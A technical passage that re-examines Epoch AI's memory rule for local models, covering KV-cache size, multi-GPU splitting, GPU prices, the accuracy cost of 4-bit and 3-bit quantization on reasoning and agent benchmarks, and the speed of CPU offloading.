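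A flat 2 GiB is only a rough allowance for overhead, which also depends on the software. On a MacBook, Migdał ran the same 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits in two programs. One used 28 GB of memory and the other 41 GB. Part of the difference may come from how early each program reserves memory for the cache, and a Mac manages memory differently from a graphics card.

### How the KV cache grows

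A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. For every token, the layer calculates a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes. The model stores both so that it doesn't have to recalculate them every time it processes a new token.

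Attention runs several times in parallel within a layer, and each of these parallel parts is called a head. The head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. The size of the cache in bytes is therefore

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value.

Qwen3-32B, a dense model that Alibaba released in April 2025, makes a useful example because it is close to Epoch's limits. Partimus' *qwen3 32b* gives it 32.8 billion parameters, 64 layers and 8 key-value heads. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has the same layer and head counts for a model of this design. The default head size for Qwen3 models in EasyDeL, a software library for training and running models, is 128. If the cache stores each number in 8 bits, or one byte, as Epoch assumes, each token takes up

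2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 1 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

At that rate, 8,192 tokens need exactly 1 GiB, less than a sixth of the 6.6 GiB Epoch allows. The full allowance would hold about 54,000 tokens, more than the 32,768 that Qwen3-32B handles natively.

Epoch says it assumed the depth and width of a "Llama-class" model, and the gap probably comes from how such a model shares its keys and values. Qwen3-32B uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of eight query heads shares one key-value head. It has 64 query heads, which look up information in the cache. Without this sharing, 8,192 tokens would need 8 GiB. The older Qwen2.5-32B has 40 query heads, according to its configuration on Hugging Face, and would need 5 GiB without sharing. Epoch's 6.6 GiB is between the two, so it looks like an estimate for a model without sharing. Qwen2.5-32B also uses grouped-query attention, and with 64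 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, it also needs only 1 GiB.

The table recalculates the limits for three cache sizes, keeping Epoch's other assumptions.

| KV cache | Tokens it holds at Epoch's rate | Tokens it holds in Qwen3-32B's design | Most parameters on 24 GB | Most parameters on 32 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GiB | About 1,200 | 8,000 | 38 billion | 53 billion |
| 6.6 GiB | 8,000 | 54,000 | 27 billion | 42 billion |
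| 15 GiB | 20,000 | 123,000 | 11 billion | 25 billion |

The size limit affects the measured lag. In September 2024, the best model under Epoch's 28-billion-parameter limit was Mistral Small 2, which scored 38% on GPQA Diamond. The first frontier model in Epoch's data to reach that score was a GPT-4 version from November 2023, 10.4 months earlier. Qwen2.5-32B came out on the same day as Mistral Small 2 and scored 47%, but its 33 billion parameters put it over the limit. Even as a 20 GB file, it would have fitted on an RTX 4090 with a 1 GiB cache. It scored level with Claude 3 Opus from February 2024, so including it would have reduced the lag to 6.6 months.

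### Text length for reasoning models and agents

A cache for 8,000 tokens is enough for a short question and answer, but reasoning models can write far more before they answer. Epoch found that their average output was growing fivefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models, and could reach 20,000 tokens. It estimated that the cache would need 15 GiB at that length, which explains the last row of the table. It therefore described its limits as somewhat high for long texts.

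Grouped-query attention makes the correction much smaller. In Qwen3-32B's design, 20,000 tokens take up 2.4 GiB, so a model of about 36 billion parameters fits in 24 GB and one of about 50 billion fits in 32 GB. Someone reproducing a reasoning model's benchmark scores at home can therefore usually run a larger model than Epoch's rule allows, as long as the model file is no bigger than Epoch assumes.

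Agents need even more memory, because their context (the text a model can refer to at one time) fills up with instructions, files and tool output. Migdał set aside 65,536 tokens of context to run Qwen 3.6 27B with a coding agent. A model with Qwen3-32B's design needs 8 GiB to hold that many tokens, which lowers the limits to about 25 and 39 billion parameters. Epoch's limits of 28 and 40 billion are about right for agents of this kind, although Epoch assumed a shorter context and a less efficient model. For an agent that needs about 120,000 tokens of context, the 15 GiB row applies, with limits of 11 and 25 billion.

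A lag measured on short questions can understate the lag for agentic work, because the model that set the record may not fit in memory alongside the text an agent needs. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, Qwen3-32B's weights leave room on a 24 GB card for nearly 32,000 tokens. Playtech says a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 20 GB, which would leave room for only about 14,000 tokens.

Storing the cache in 4 bits instead of 8 would double the number of tokens, possibly at some cost in accuracy.

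### Designs that need less cache

Some models from 2026 use ordinary attention in only a few of their layers. According to FriendliAI's *How this was quantized*, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 40 layers in ten groups of four. Three layers in each group use linear attention, which condenses earlier text into a fixed amount of memory. Only the other ten layers have a KV cache that grows with the text, and each has just 2 key-value heads.

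If we assume a head size of 256, twice that of Qwen3-32B, each token needs

2 × 10 × 2 × 256 × 1 = 10,240 bytes, or 10 KiB.

That is about a thirteenth of the cache per token in Qwen3-32B. The 65,536 tokens for a coding agent would take up 0.6 GiB instead of 8 GiB. Whether a model like this fits therefore depends almost entirely on its file size, even with a long context.

Experience with the dense Qwen 3.6 27B also suggests that Epoch's rate is too high for this model. Migdał quotes a user who ran it on an RTX 5090 with 123,000 tokens of context and used about 28 of the card's 32 GB. The model was in a 6-bit format, larger than the 4-bit version, and the cache was in 4 bits. At Epoch's rate, a 4-bit cache of that length would have needed about 50 GiB by itself. This is one user's forum report, but no plausible error in it would explain a difference that large.

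A single parameter limit can't cover both kinds of model. An analyst could instead set the amount of memory and the length of text, then check each model's file size and cache separately.

### Decimal and binary gigabytes

Epoch's conversion from 24 GB to 22.4 GiB assumes that card makers count in decimal gigabytes. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* specification lists "32 GB GDDR7" without defining the unit. But memory chips normally come in binary sizes, so cards sold as 24 GB and 32 GB probably hold 24 and 32 GiB. Owners can check with nvidia-smi, a program included with Nvidia's driver that reports memory in MiB (1 GiB is 1,024 MiB). A card with 24 GiB would show roughly 24,600 MiB, and one with 24 billion bytes about 22,900.

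With binary units, Epoch's first limit rises from 27 to about 31 billion parameters and the second from 42 to about 47 billion. The extra 1.6 GiB on the smaller card matters most for models that almost fit. The 23 GB file for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B is 21.4 GiB, and overhead brings the total to 23.4 GiB, which is too much for a card with 22.4 GiB. On a card with 24 GiB, about 0.6 GiB would remain, enough for around 60,000 tokens at 10 KiB each. In practice the fit would be very tight, since the screen and other programs also use some of the memory, and Mori Shige recommends the model for 32 GB cards.

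The rest of this section keeps Epoch's decimal units so that its figures can be compared with Epoch's.

### Splitting a model between two cards

A second card adds its whole memory and another 2 GiB of overhead, but the model still needs only one cache. With Epoch's 6.6 GiB cache, two 24 GB cards have

2 × 22.4 − 2 × 2 − 6.6 = 34.1 GiB

left for weights, or room for about 68 billion parameters. Two 32 GB cards can hold about 97 billion. Both limits are more than twice the limit for one card, because the second card doesn't have to make room for another cache. If the cache grows to 15 GiB, the limits are about 51 and 81 billion.

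The simplest way to split a model is by layers. With a 64-layer model, the first card might hold layers 1 to 32 and the second layers 33 to 64, each with the cache for its own layers. For every new token, the first card runs its layers and passes a small set of intermediate results to the second. Because only one card works at a time, a single conversation runs no faster than it would on one card with enough memory.

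Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer instead. Both cards work at the same time and combine their results several times per token, which can be faster but needs a fast connection between them. The cache can be divided by heads, so each card would store the cache for four of Qwen3-32B's eight key-value heads. vLLM's *Qwen3 32B* recipe divides the model this way across four Google TPU chips. The vLLM program uses 90% of a device's memory by default. On two 24 GB cards, that would leave about 4.5 GiB unused, close to the 4 GiB the formula allows for overhead.

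The limits for two cards exclude some models that people commonly run on them. A 70-billion-parameter model is just over the limit for two 24 GB cards, but it fits if its cache stays below about 5.5 GiB. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, is over the limit for two RTX 5090s. Its weights and overhead take up 58.8 of the cards' 59.6 GiB, so it would load but have less than 1 GiB left for its cache.

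Mori Shige's table also lists Qwen3.5-122B-A10B for machines with two cards or at least 64 GB. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 61.4 GiB, so running it on two RTX 5090s would require a smaller version or keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory.

### Limits that stay fixed and limits that move

Epoch uses a moving limit, which rose when the RTX 5090 appeared, so the gains in its local scores reflect both better models and better hardware. Epoch lists progress in graphics cards as one reason local models keep up.

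We can separate the two effects with Epoch's GPQA Diamond scores. Between mid-September 2024 and July 2025, the best local score rose from 38% to 74% under the moving limit, a gain of 36 points. The gain is smaller if the limit stays the same throughout:

| Limit | Best model in September 2024 | Best model in July 2025 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 billion, then 40 billion | Mistral Small 2, 38% | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 74% | 36 |
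| 28 billion throughout | Mistral Small 2, 38% | Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, 69% | 31 |
| 40 billion throughout | Qwen2.5-32B, 47% | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 74% | 27 |

The higher limit accounts for 5 to 9 of the 36 points, depending on which limit we hold fixed. The frontier gains about 28 points a year on this test, so that equals two to four months of progress.

On LM Arena, the parameter limit also affects the lag directly. At the end of July 2025, the best-rated model under 28 billion parameters was Gemma 3 27B. The first frontier model rated above it had come out 9.2 months earlier. Under the 40-billion limit, the best-rated model was Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, with a lag of 7.8 months.

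Better hardware may not account for any of this. If 20,000 tokens need only 2.4 GiB, the limit for a 24 GB card is about 36 billion parameters, so EXAONE 4.0 32B would have run on the older RTX 4090. But if the model's 4-bit file takes up 0.66 bytes per parameter, the limit is 29 billion and EXAONE needs the newer RTX 5090. Whether the RTX 5090 contributed to that record therefore depends on the assumed size of a 4-bit file.

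A fixed limit is better for measuring how fast developers improve models of a given size, while a moving limit shows what someone with the best gaming card of the day can run. The moving limit also rarely changes, since the memory of Nvidia's top gaming card has increased only once in the roughly six years since the RTX 3090. That card and the RTX 4090 both had 24 GB. A rumoured 24 GB RTX 5080 wouldn't raise the maximum, and TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026) reports that it probably won't arrive in January 2027 as expected.

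### Limits based on price

Neither kind of limit accounts for what people can afford. The RTX 5090's starting price was around $2,000 in January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Is Nvidia RTX 5090 Scalping Bubble Bursting?* (2026). A standard model cost $5,090 around the start of September 2026, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). TechRadar reported that the US price in TechSpot's monthly survey was $9,400 in October, mainly because of a shortage of memory chips. Prices then eased, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* (2026) found the cheapest at $6,599.

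In August 2025, $2,500 bought a new Nvidia RTX 5090, but in October 2026 it was only enough for a new RTX 5080, at $2,200. The 5080 has 16 GB of memory, which holds about 13 billion parameters by Epoch's formula. In Epoch's 2025 data, the best model of that size scored 63% on GPQA Diamond, 11 points less than EXAONE. At the frontier's pace, dropping from the 5090's size limit to the 5080's would have added about five months to the lag without any model getting worse.

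The result is very different with used cards. UNIAN's *Експерти назвали 6 вживаних відеокарт* (2026) cites price estimates from the technology site XDA Developers for three 24 GB cards: about $1,500 for an RTX 3090, at least $3,000 for an RTX 4090, and $1,000 to $1,200 for AMD's RX 7900 XTX. The table shows what each rule would allow late in 2026, using Epoch's 6.6 GiB cache and ignoring the cost of the rest of the computer.

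| Rule | Hardware | Most parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 24 GB | RTX 3090 or RTX 4090 | 27 billion |
| Largest gaming card | RTX 5090 | 42 billion |
| New Nvidia card under $2,500 | RTX 5080 | 13 billion |
| One used Nvidia card under $2,500 | RTX 3090 | 27 billion |
| Any used cards under $2,500 | Two RX 7900 XTX | 68 billion |

Two used RTX 3090s would cost about $3,000, less than half the price of the cheapest new RTX 5090, and have 48 GB in total, compared with the 5090's 32 GB. Anyone setting a price limit therefore has to specify whether it includes used cards and more than one card, and the date of the prices. Prices nearly doubled between September and October 2026, so a lag based on them could change by months within weeks.

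A strict price limit would also admit computers without a separate graphics card. Mori Shige found mini PCs with 128 GB of memory, shared between the processor and the built-in graphics, for $1,800 to $2,000 in July 2026, though some sellers asked over $3,000. These PCs can store much larger models than any gaming card can, but they read their memory far more slowly. On a comparable machine, Nvidia's DGX Spark, a dense 70-billion-parameter model produced only a few tokens a second. A price limit would also need a minimum speed, or the record would go to models too slow for most people to use.

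## Testing what quantization costs

Epoch AI's memory rule assumes that people at home run 4-bit models, but most of the scores it compares with the frontier probably come from higher-precision versions. Epoch's write-up doesn't give the precision used for any score. Its preferred source, Artificial Analysis, generally tests open models through hosting companies, which often run them at 8 or 16 bits, and developers usually report results for the 16-bit version. If most of the scores do come from higher-precision versions, the measured lag is too short by however many months the performance lost at 4 bits would add.

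Epoch AI warns that quantizing a model to well below 4 bits greatly reduces its quality, but it deducts nothing for the 4-bit quantization it assumes. Migdał's article on Qwen 3.6 27B also makes no adjustment for quantization. He quotes an Artificial Analysis score that puts the model level with GPT-5, but he ran an 8-bit file on a MacBook and says gaming cards need smaller ones. Most tests support his expectation that 8-bit quantization makes little difference, but the loss at 4 bits is harder to estimate.

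### How 4-bit storage works

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. A block of weights, often 32 or 128 of them, shares one set of levels. In the basic method that Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, describe, the distance between levels is

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᵇ − 1),

where b is the number of bits. Take a block of eight weights that runs from −0.42 to 0.33. At 4 bits the step is 0.75/15, or 0.05, and the file stores how many steps each weight lies above the smallest one.

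| Original weight | Stored code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | 0 |
| −0.19 | 5 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| −0.06 | 7 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| 0.14 | 11 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| 0.25 | 13 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| 0.33 | 15 | 0.33 | 0 |

No error can exceed half a step, or 0.025. The step grows to 0.107 at 3 bits and 0.25 at 2 bits, so each bit removed roughly doubles the possible error. One unusually large weight also raises the possible error for the whole block. If the largest weight were 1.08 instead of 0.33, the step would double to 0.10 for all eight weights. Smaller blocks limit this effect to fewer weights, but the file then has to store more steps and starting values.

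This extra data is one reason a 4-bit file averages more than 4 bits per weight. With a 16-bit step and a 16-bit starting value, a block of 128 weights takes 4 + 32/128 = 4.25 bits per weight, and a block of 32 takes 5. The other reason is that developers keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. If 5% of the weights stay at 16 bits and the rest take 4.25, the average is 4.84. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4-bit quantization shrank the models tested by a factor of about 3.4 rather than 4, so they averaged about 4.7 bits per weight.

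File labels are only a rough guide. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) compares 13 formats for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, and four of the formats are nominally 4-bit. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) lists a file labelled 3.00 bits that averages 3.77.

Files of the same size can also differ in quality, because better methods do more than round each weight to the nearest level. GPTQ adjusts the weights it hasn't rounded yet to compensate for errors it has already made. AWQ rescales the weights that affect the output most, so rounding changes them less. Both use sample text to estimate which errors matter.

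### Losses on reasoning tests

Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on three mathematics tests, GPQA Diamond and a programming test. The table gives their results for two models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on R1's answers. The last column converts the change on GPQA into months by dividing it by 2.3 points a month, the frontier's rate of improvement in Epoch AI's data.

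| Model and method | Average change at 4 bits, in points | Average change at 3 bits | GPQA change at 4 bits | Months added to the GPQA lag at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, AWQ | −1.9 | −5.3 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| 14B, GPTQ | −1.6 | −2.8 | −4.0 | 1.8 |
| 32B, AWQ | −0.8 | −3.2 | −1.5 | 0.7 |
| 32B, GPTQ | −1.8 | −4.8 | +2.0 | −0.9 |

The GPQA results are too noisy to use by themselves. The test has 198 questions, and every score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers, which suggests a single run. In a single run, a score near 64% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Using the same questions at both precisions removes some of this noise, but the 32B model's higher score after GPTQ quantization is surely still due to noise. The averages over five tests are more reliable, and they fall by 1 to 2 points at 4 bits and 3 to 5 at 3 bits.

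Quantization lowered scores more on harder tests. When Liu and colleagues stored the weights, cache and intermediate results of DeepSeek's 32B model in 4 bits, it lost 4.2 points on competition mathematics but nothing on primary-school problems. The loss also seems to depend on how a model learned to reason. With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on competition mathematics, compared with 10 for DeepSeek's model. A single correction for all local models would therefore be wrong for many of them.

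Quantization can make a model take longer to answer as well as make it less accurate. At 3 bits, the models, especially the smallest ones, tended to write longer answers, though at 4 bits the length hardly changed. *GSQ* (2026), which tests 3-bit and 2-bit files of Qwen3-8B, also notes that low-bit models tend to use more tokens. A fixed token limit would cut off some of these longer answers.

### Converting points into months

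In a trend fit, quantization lengthens the lag by the points lost divided by the points the frontier gains per month, as does any other error that lowers the local scores. In Epoch AI's data, the GPQA frontier rose from 31% in June 2023 to 87% in July 2025, or about 2.3 points a month, so a two-point loss added nearly a month to the lag. The MMLU-Pro frontier rose from 49% in July 2023 to 87% in August 2025, or about 1.5 points a month, so the same loss added 1.3 months. Converting a loss to months therefore requires the frontier's monthly gain on the same test.

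If every local model in the consumer-card study lost 1 to 2 points on GPQA, the average lag would rise from 7.4 months to about 8. This correction is small compared with the effect of changing the test or the parameter limit.

Under the single-model rule, a two-point drop in GPQA score can leave a model's lag unchanged or add several months to it. EXAONE 4.0 32B would still match o1 if its score fell from 74% to 72%, because the previous frontier record was 62%. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 56%, which put it 2.5 months behind o1-mini. At 54%, it would match the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, and its lag would be 5.3 months.

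### Tool use

Quantization might hurt an agent more than these reasoning tests suggest, because an agent makes many decisions in a row and one bad decision can spoil the rest. Or it might hurt an agent less, because the agent can notice an error and try again.

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, using several models small enough to run on gaming cards. The models acted as agents handling customer-service requests from a simulated user in τ²-bench, a test of tool use. Four models attempted 114 retail and 114 telecoms tasks, four times each at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Two older Qwen models ran only the telecoms tasks. The telecoms results for the first four models are below. An invalid call is an attempt to use a tool that the agent doesn't have.

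| Model | Score at 16 bits | Score at 4 bits | Invalid calls at 16 bits | Invalid calls at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

No model's score changed significantly in either setting, and repeating one run at the same precision changed its score by about 1.5 points. But the share of Gemma 4 31B's calls that were invalid doubled at 4 bits. Nearly all of these invalid calls were attempts to use tools that only the customer had, a mistake the model already made at 16 bits.

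The score doesn't reflect this because τ²-bench allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results from existing logs with a limit of two, the 4-bit Gemma fell 16.7 points behind the 16-bit version instead of 1.3. They didn't rerun the agents, but the recalculation shows how a harness that allows many failed calls can make quantization look harmless. Prompting the agent to diagnose each failed call and try again raised the 4-bit score to 71.3%.

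Coding agents show a similar pattern. Mehboob and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5-Coder models and Mistral's Devstral on 115 competition problems, with three runs per problem and up to five chances to execute code. None of the 4-bit versions was significantly worse. The 32B Qwen model's success rate fell the most, from 13.9% to 10.7% with AWQ, a loss of nearly a quarter of its successes. This drop narrowly missed significance when the researchers treated each problem as one unit (p = 0.051). The test was too hard to measure small losses well, so the result doesn't establish that 4-bit quantization doesn't reduce performance.

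The 7B model's score hardly changed with 4-bit AWQ, but the model relied more on running code. At 16 bits, it solved 27 problems, 17 of them without running any code. With AWQ, it solved 25, all after running code. Someone who used the 4-bit model without a code tool might have seen a large drop in score.

Evidence from smaller models is mixed. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) report a loss of 1% to 3% at 4 bits on tool use and planning, but 10% to 15% on what they call real-world applications. These include text games and simulated science experiments, some with only 20 to 90 environments, and the models tested on them had at most about 8 billion parameters. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested tool use in Polish and found no clear loss for a 7B model between 8 and 3 bits.

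The choice of prompt can affect test results more than the choice of precision. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) measured how well two small models recovered from broken tools on 20 tasks. Qwen2.5-7B did between 50 points worse and 35 points better at 8 bits than at 4, depending on the prompt.

### Long software tasks

Kim's tests come closest to the long, unattended work that people want from a local agent. They use Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks that average about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes each. Kim, who works at Nari Labs, tested the company's own quantization method and compared it with results from Unsloth, which publishes quantized models.

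| File | Bits per weight | Who tested it | Tasks solved, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth UD-IQ4_XS | 4.16 | Unsloth | 90% |
| Unsloth UD-Q3_K_XL | 3.80 | Unsloth | 93% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_S | 3.50 | Unsloth | 88% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | Unsloth | 63% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_S | 2.50 | Unsloth | 54% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | Kim | 107% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | Kim | 105% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | Kim | 75% |

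In Unsloth's results, the losses are moderate down to about 3.5 bits and grow quickly below that. The 3.8-bit file scored higher than the 4.16-bit one, so differences of a few percentage points are probably noise. Kim also cites a 4-bit version from NVIDIA that solved at least as many tasks as the original.

The 3.00-bit GSQ-RCO file that lost over a third of its DeepSWE successes scored 96.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the 16-bit model. A short test can therefore miss most of the damage, particularly when scores are close to 100%.

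NariQ's files did much better at the same size. Kim chose which errors to minimise using recordings of the 16-bit model working as an agent, counting only the tokens the model had written, whereas many other methods use short pieces of web text. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, though, because Kim's agents ran in a different harness from Unsloth's and had one attempt per task. At 3 bits, the average share of new tests passed rose by 1.9 points, with a standard error of 3.2, which is still consistent with a real loss of 4 points. Independent tests on other models would help settle whether 3 bits are enough.

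Quantization can hurt long tasks more than short ones even if the model doesn't get worse as it goes along, because a longer task has more steps at which something can go wrong. Jang and colleagues found that quantization raised Gemma's rate of invalid calls by a factor of 1.3 to 2 at every stage of a conversation, with no sign that the factor grew. If quantization adds a 0.2% chance per step of an error the agent never repairs, it spoils 2% of 10-step tasks and 26% of 150-step tasks.

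To convert these losses into months, an analyst would need frontier scores on DeepSWE from the same harness, because GPQA's rate of 2.3 points a month doesn't apply to these losses.

### A larger model at fewer bits

A given file size can hold either a large model with coarse rounding or a smaller one with fine rounding. Down to about 4 bits, the larger model usually scores higher. Liu and colleagues found that a 14B model averaged about 70% at 4 bits, while a 7B model, which takes up roughly the same memory at 8 bits, averaged 62% to 64%.

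Below 4 bits, a larger model mostly loses its advantage over a smaller one that uses the same amount of memory. The 32B model averaged 71.3% with 3-bit AWQ weights, which take up about 14.5 GB. The 14B model needs about the same memory at 8 bits and averaged 70.6% to 72.9%, depending on the quantization method.

Using 3-bit files would raise Epoch AI's parameter limit for a 24 GB card from 27 billion to about 36 billion, at 3.25 bits per weight. In July 2025, the higher limit would have admitted EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 74% on GPQA, alongside Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, which scored 69%. If quantization had lowered both scores about as much as it did for DeepSeek's models of similar size, Phi would have scored about 67% at 4 bits and EXAONE 69% to 71% at 3 bits. Choosing EXAONE would have shortened the lag on GPQA by one or two months, but the DeepSWE results suggest it could have been the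 worse choice for an agent.

### Quantizing the KV cache

Rounding the numbers in a model's key-value cache also lowers its accuracy, by an amount that depends on the method. Liu and colleagues found that 4-bit caches lowered the accuracy of the 14B and 32B models by less than one point on average. For the 7B model, one method lowered the average by 1.7 points, while another lowered it from 63% to 6% because a few extreme values in the model's keys and values made the rounding very inaccurate.

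*UltraQuant* (Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues, 2026) tested 4-bit caches on longer tasks. On 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the large open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 solved 62 with a 16-bit cache, 62 with an 8-bit cache and 59 with the paper's 4-bit format. Qwen3-235B solved 28, 21 and 24, respectively. An 8-bit cache should lose less than a 4-bit one, but Qwen3-235B solved fewer tasks with it, so differences of this size are mostly noise. On GPQA, Qwen3-32B gained 5.6 points with the 4-bit cache, which would shorten the lag by an implausible 2.4 months.

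Quantization more clearly reduced MiniMax's ability to find information in long texts. On RULER, which tests retrieval from texts of up to 131,000 tokens, MiniMax's score fell from 74.0% to 67.1%, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's stayed at 99.4%.

UltraQuant saves less memory than storing every value in 4 bits would. Every 32 values share an 8-bit scale, so each value takes 4.25 bits, and the first two and last two attention layers keep 16-bit caches. For a model with 64 such layers, like Qwen3-32B, the average is 5 bits. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has only ten layers with a growing cache, so keeping four of them at 16 bits would raise the average to 9 bits, more than an ordinary 8-bit cache uses. If Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has the same design, its perfect retention on RULER is weak evidence of how well a cache stored entirely in 4 bits works.

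### Models trained for 4 bits

Some developers include the rounding in training so that the model learns to work with it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b this way, released most of its weights in a 4-bit format, and tested it in that form. Its published scores therefore need no correction for quantization if the evaluator and the home user both run the released version.

In Epoch AI's data, gpt-oss-20b scored 49 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2025. The first frontier model to score higher was o1, eight months earlier. This eight-month lag does not need to be increased to account for 4-bit weights.

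A developer can also retrain an existing model for 4 bits, as Google did with Gemma 3. The retrained version should lose less performance than an ordinary 4-bit file, but it still needs its own test because the original model's score applies to the 16-bit weights.

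## Testing models that exceed the card's memory

Epoch AI's consumer-card study leaves out any model that doesn't fit entirely in VRAM. People can still run such a model by offloading, or keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory. Ordinary memory is much slower, so an analyst who counts offloaded models as local has to set a minimum acceptable speed.

### How offloading works

Mixture-of-experts models suit offloading because most of their parameters are unused for any given token. A typical layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Every token also passes through the layer's attention and, in some models, through shared experts.

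*KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps the attention and shared experts in VRAM and the other experts in ordinary memory. In DeepSeek-V3, the other experts hold about 654 billion of the 671 billion parameters, according to slides on *KTransformers*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs only about 5 GB of VRAM when all its experts are in ordinary memory. The documentation page *Models* gives a minimum of 64 GB of ordinary memory and recommends 96 GB.

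To produce one token, the computer repeats these steps for each layer:

1. The graphics card runs attention, using the KV cache in VRAM.
2. The router picks the experts for this token.
3. The card sends its intermediate result, a few thousand numbers, to the main processor.
4. The processor reads the chosen experts' weights from ordinary memory and calculates their output. Meanwhile, the card runs any shared experts.
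5. The processor sends its output back, and the card combines the results and starts the next layer.

The two chips spend much of this time waiting for each other. When Chen and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 this way, the processor was busy 74% of the time and the card 28%. They made it a third faster by letting some experts finish late and feed their output into the following layer. This changes the model's calculations, and accuracy fell by up to 0.5% on average, so a score from the unmodified model doesn't exactly apply to the modified one.

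The alternative is to copy the chosen experts to the card and run them there. The link between the card and the rest of the computer limits the speed, since PCIe 4.0 carries at most 32 GB a second. *Fast Inference of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Offloading* (2023) reported 2 to 4 tokens a second with this approach for Mixtral 8x7B, an early open mixture-of-experts model, on gaming computers. Newer programs mix the two approaches. The one in *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) predicts which experts the next layer will need and copies them in advance.

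### The speed limit

A computer has to read every active weight once per token, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

A desktop computer with two channels of DDR5-5600 memory moves 8 bytes per channel 5.6 billion times a second, or about 90 GB a second. A forum test, *DGX Spark vs. Strix Halo*, lists gpt-oss-120b at 116.83 billion parameters and 59.02 GiB, which is 0.54 bytes per parameter, the same as Epoch's allowance. With 5.1 billion active parameters, its limit is

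90 / (5.1 × 0.54) ≈ 33 tokens a second.

For a dense model with 70 billion parameters, it is

90 / (70 × 0.54) ≈ 2.4 tokens a second.

The dense model's file is smaller, at 38 GB compared with 63 GB, but its speed limit is 14 times lower. If the computer copied gpt-oss-120b's active weights over PCIe 4.0 for every token, the limit would be about 12 tokens a second.

These limits assume that all the weights are in ordinary memory. When some are in VRAM, the minimum time per token is the time to read the weights in VRAM plus the time to read the rest from ordinary memory. The table assumes that each 24 GB card has room for 20 GB of weights and reads them at 1,000 GB a second.

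| Weights in VRAM | Limit for gpt-oss-120b, tokens a second | Limit for a dense 70B model, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 2.4 |
| 20 GB on one card | 46 | 4.6 |
| Up to 40 GB on two cards | 77 | 26 |

The second card makes a much bigger difference to the dense model, because the whole file then fits in VRAM.

### Measured speeds

Real machines often fall far short of these limits. In *GPT-OSS 120B*, Witt (2025) ran the model in llama.cpp on two graphics cards, one at a time. The model ran about twice as fast with only experts moved to ordinary memory as with whole layers moved there. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025) tested the same model on a smaller card with Ollama, another program for running models at home. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista Selles describes running two Qwen models on a gaming laptop in 2026.

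In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used the largest machine, a server with two processors and up to two RTX 5090s. They compared their own software with KTransformers and ik_llama.cpp, a variant of llama.cpp.

| Model | Machine | Software | Output tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | RTX 3090, EPYC 7343, 64 GB DDR4-3200 | llama.cpp | 1.4 to 1.8 |
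| gpt-oss-120b | RTX 5090 | llama.cpp | 8 to 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | RTX 4080, with 78% of the work on the processor | Ollama | 12 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Laptop with 16 GB RTX 5080 and 32 GB of memory | LM Studio | 35 to 40 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (dense) | The same laptop | LM Studio | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | Two EPYC 9355s, 1.15 TB DDR5-6400, RTX 5090s | ik_llama.cpp | 14 |
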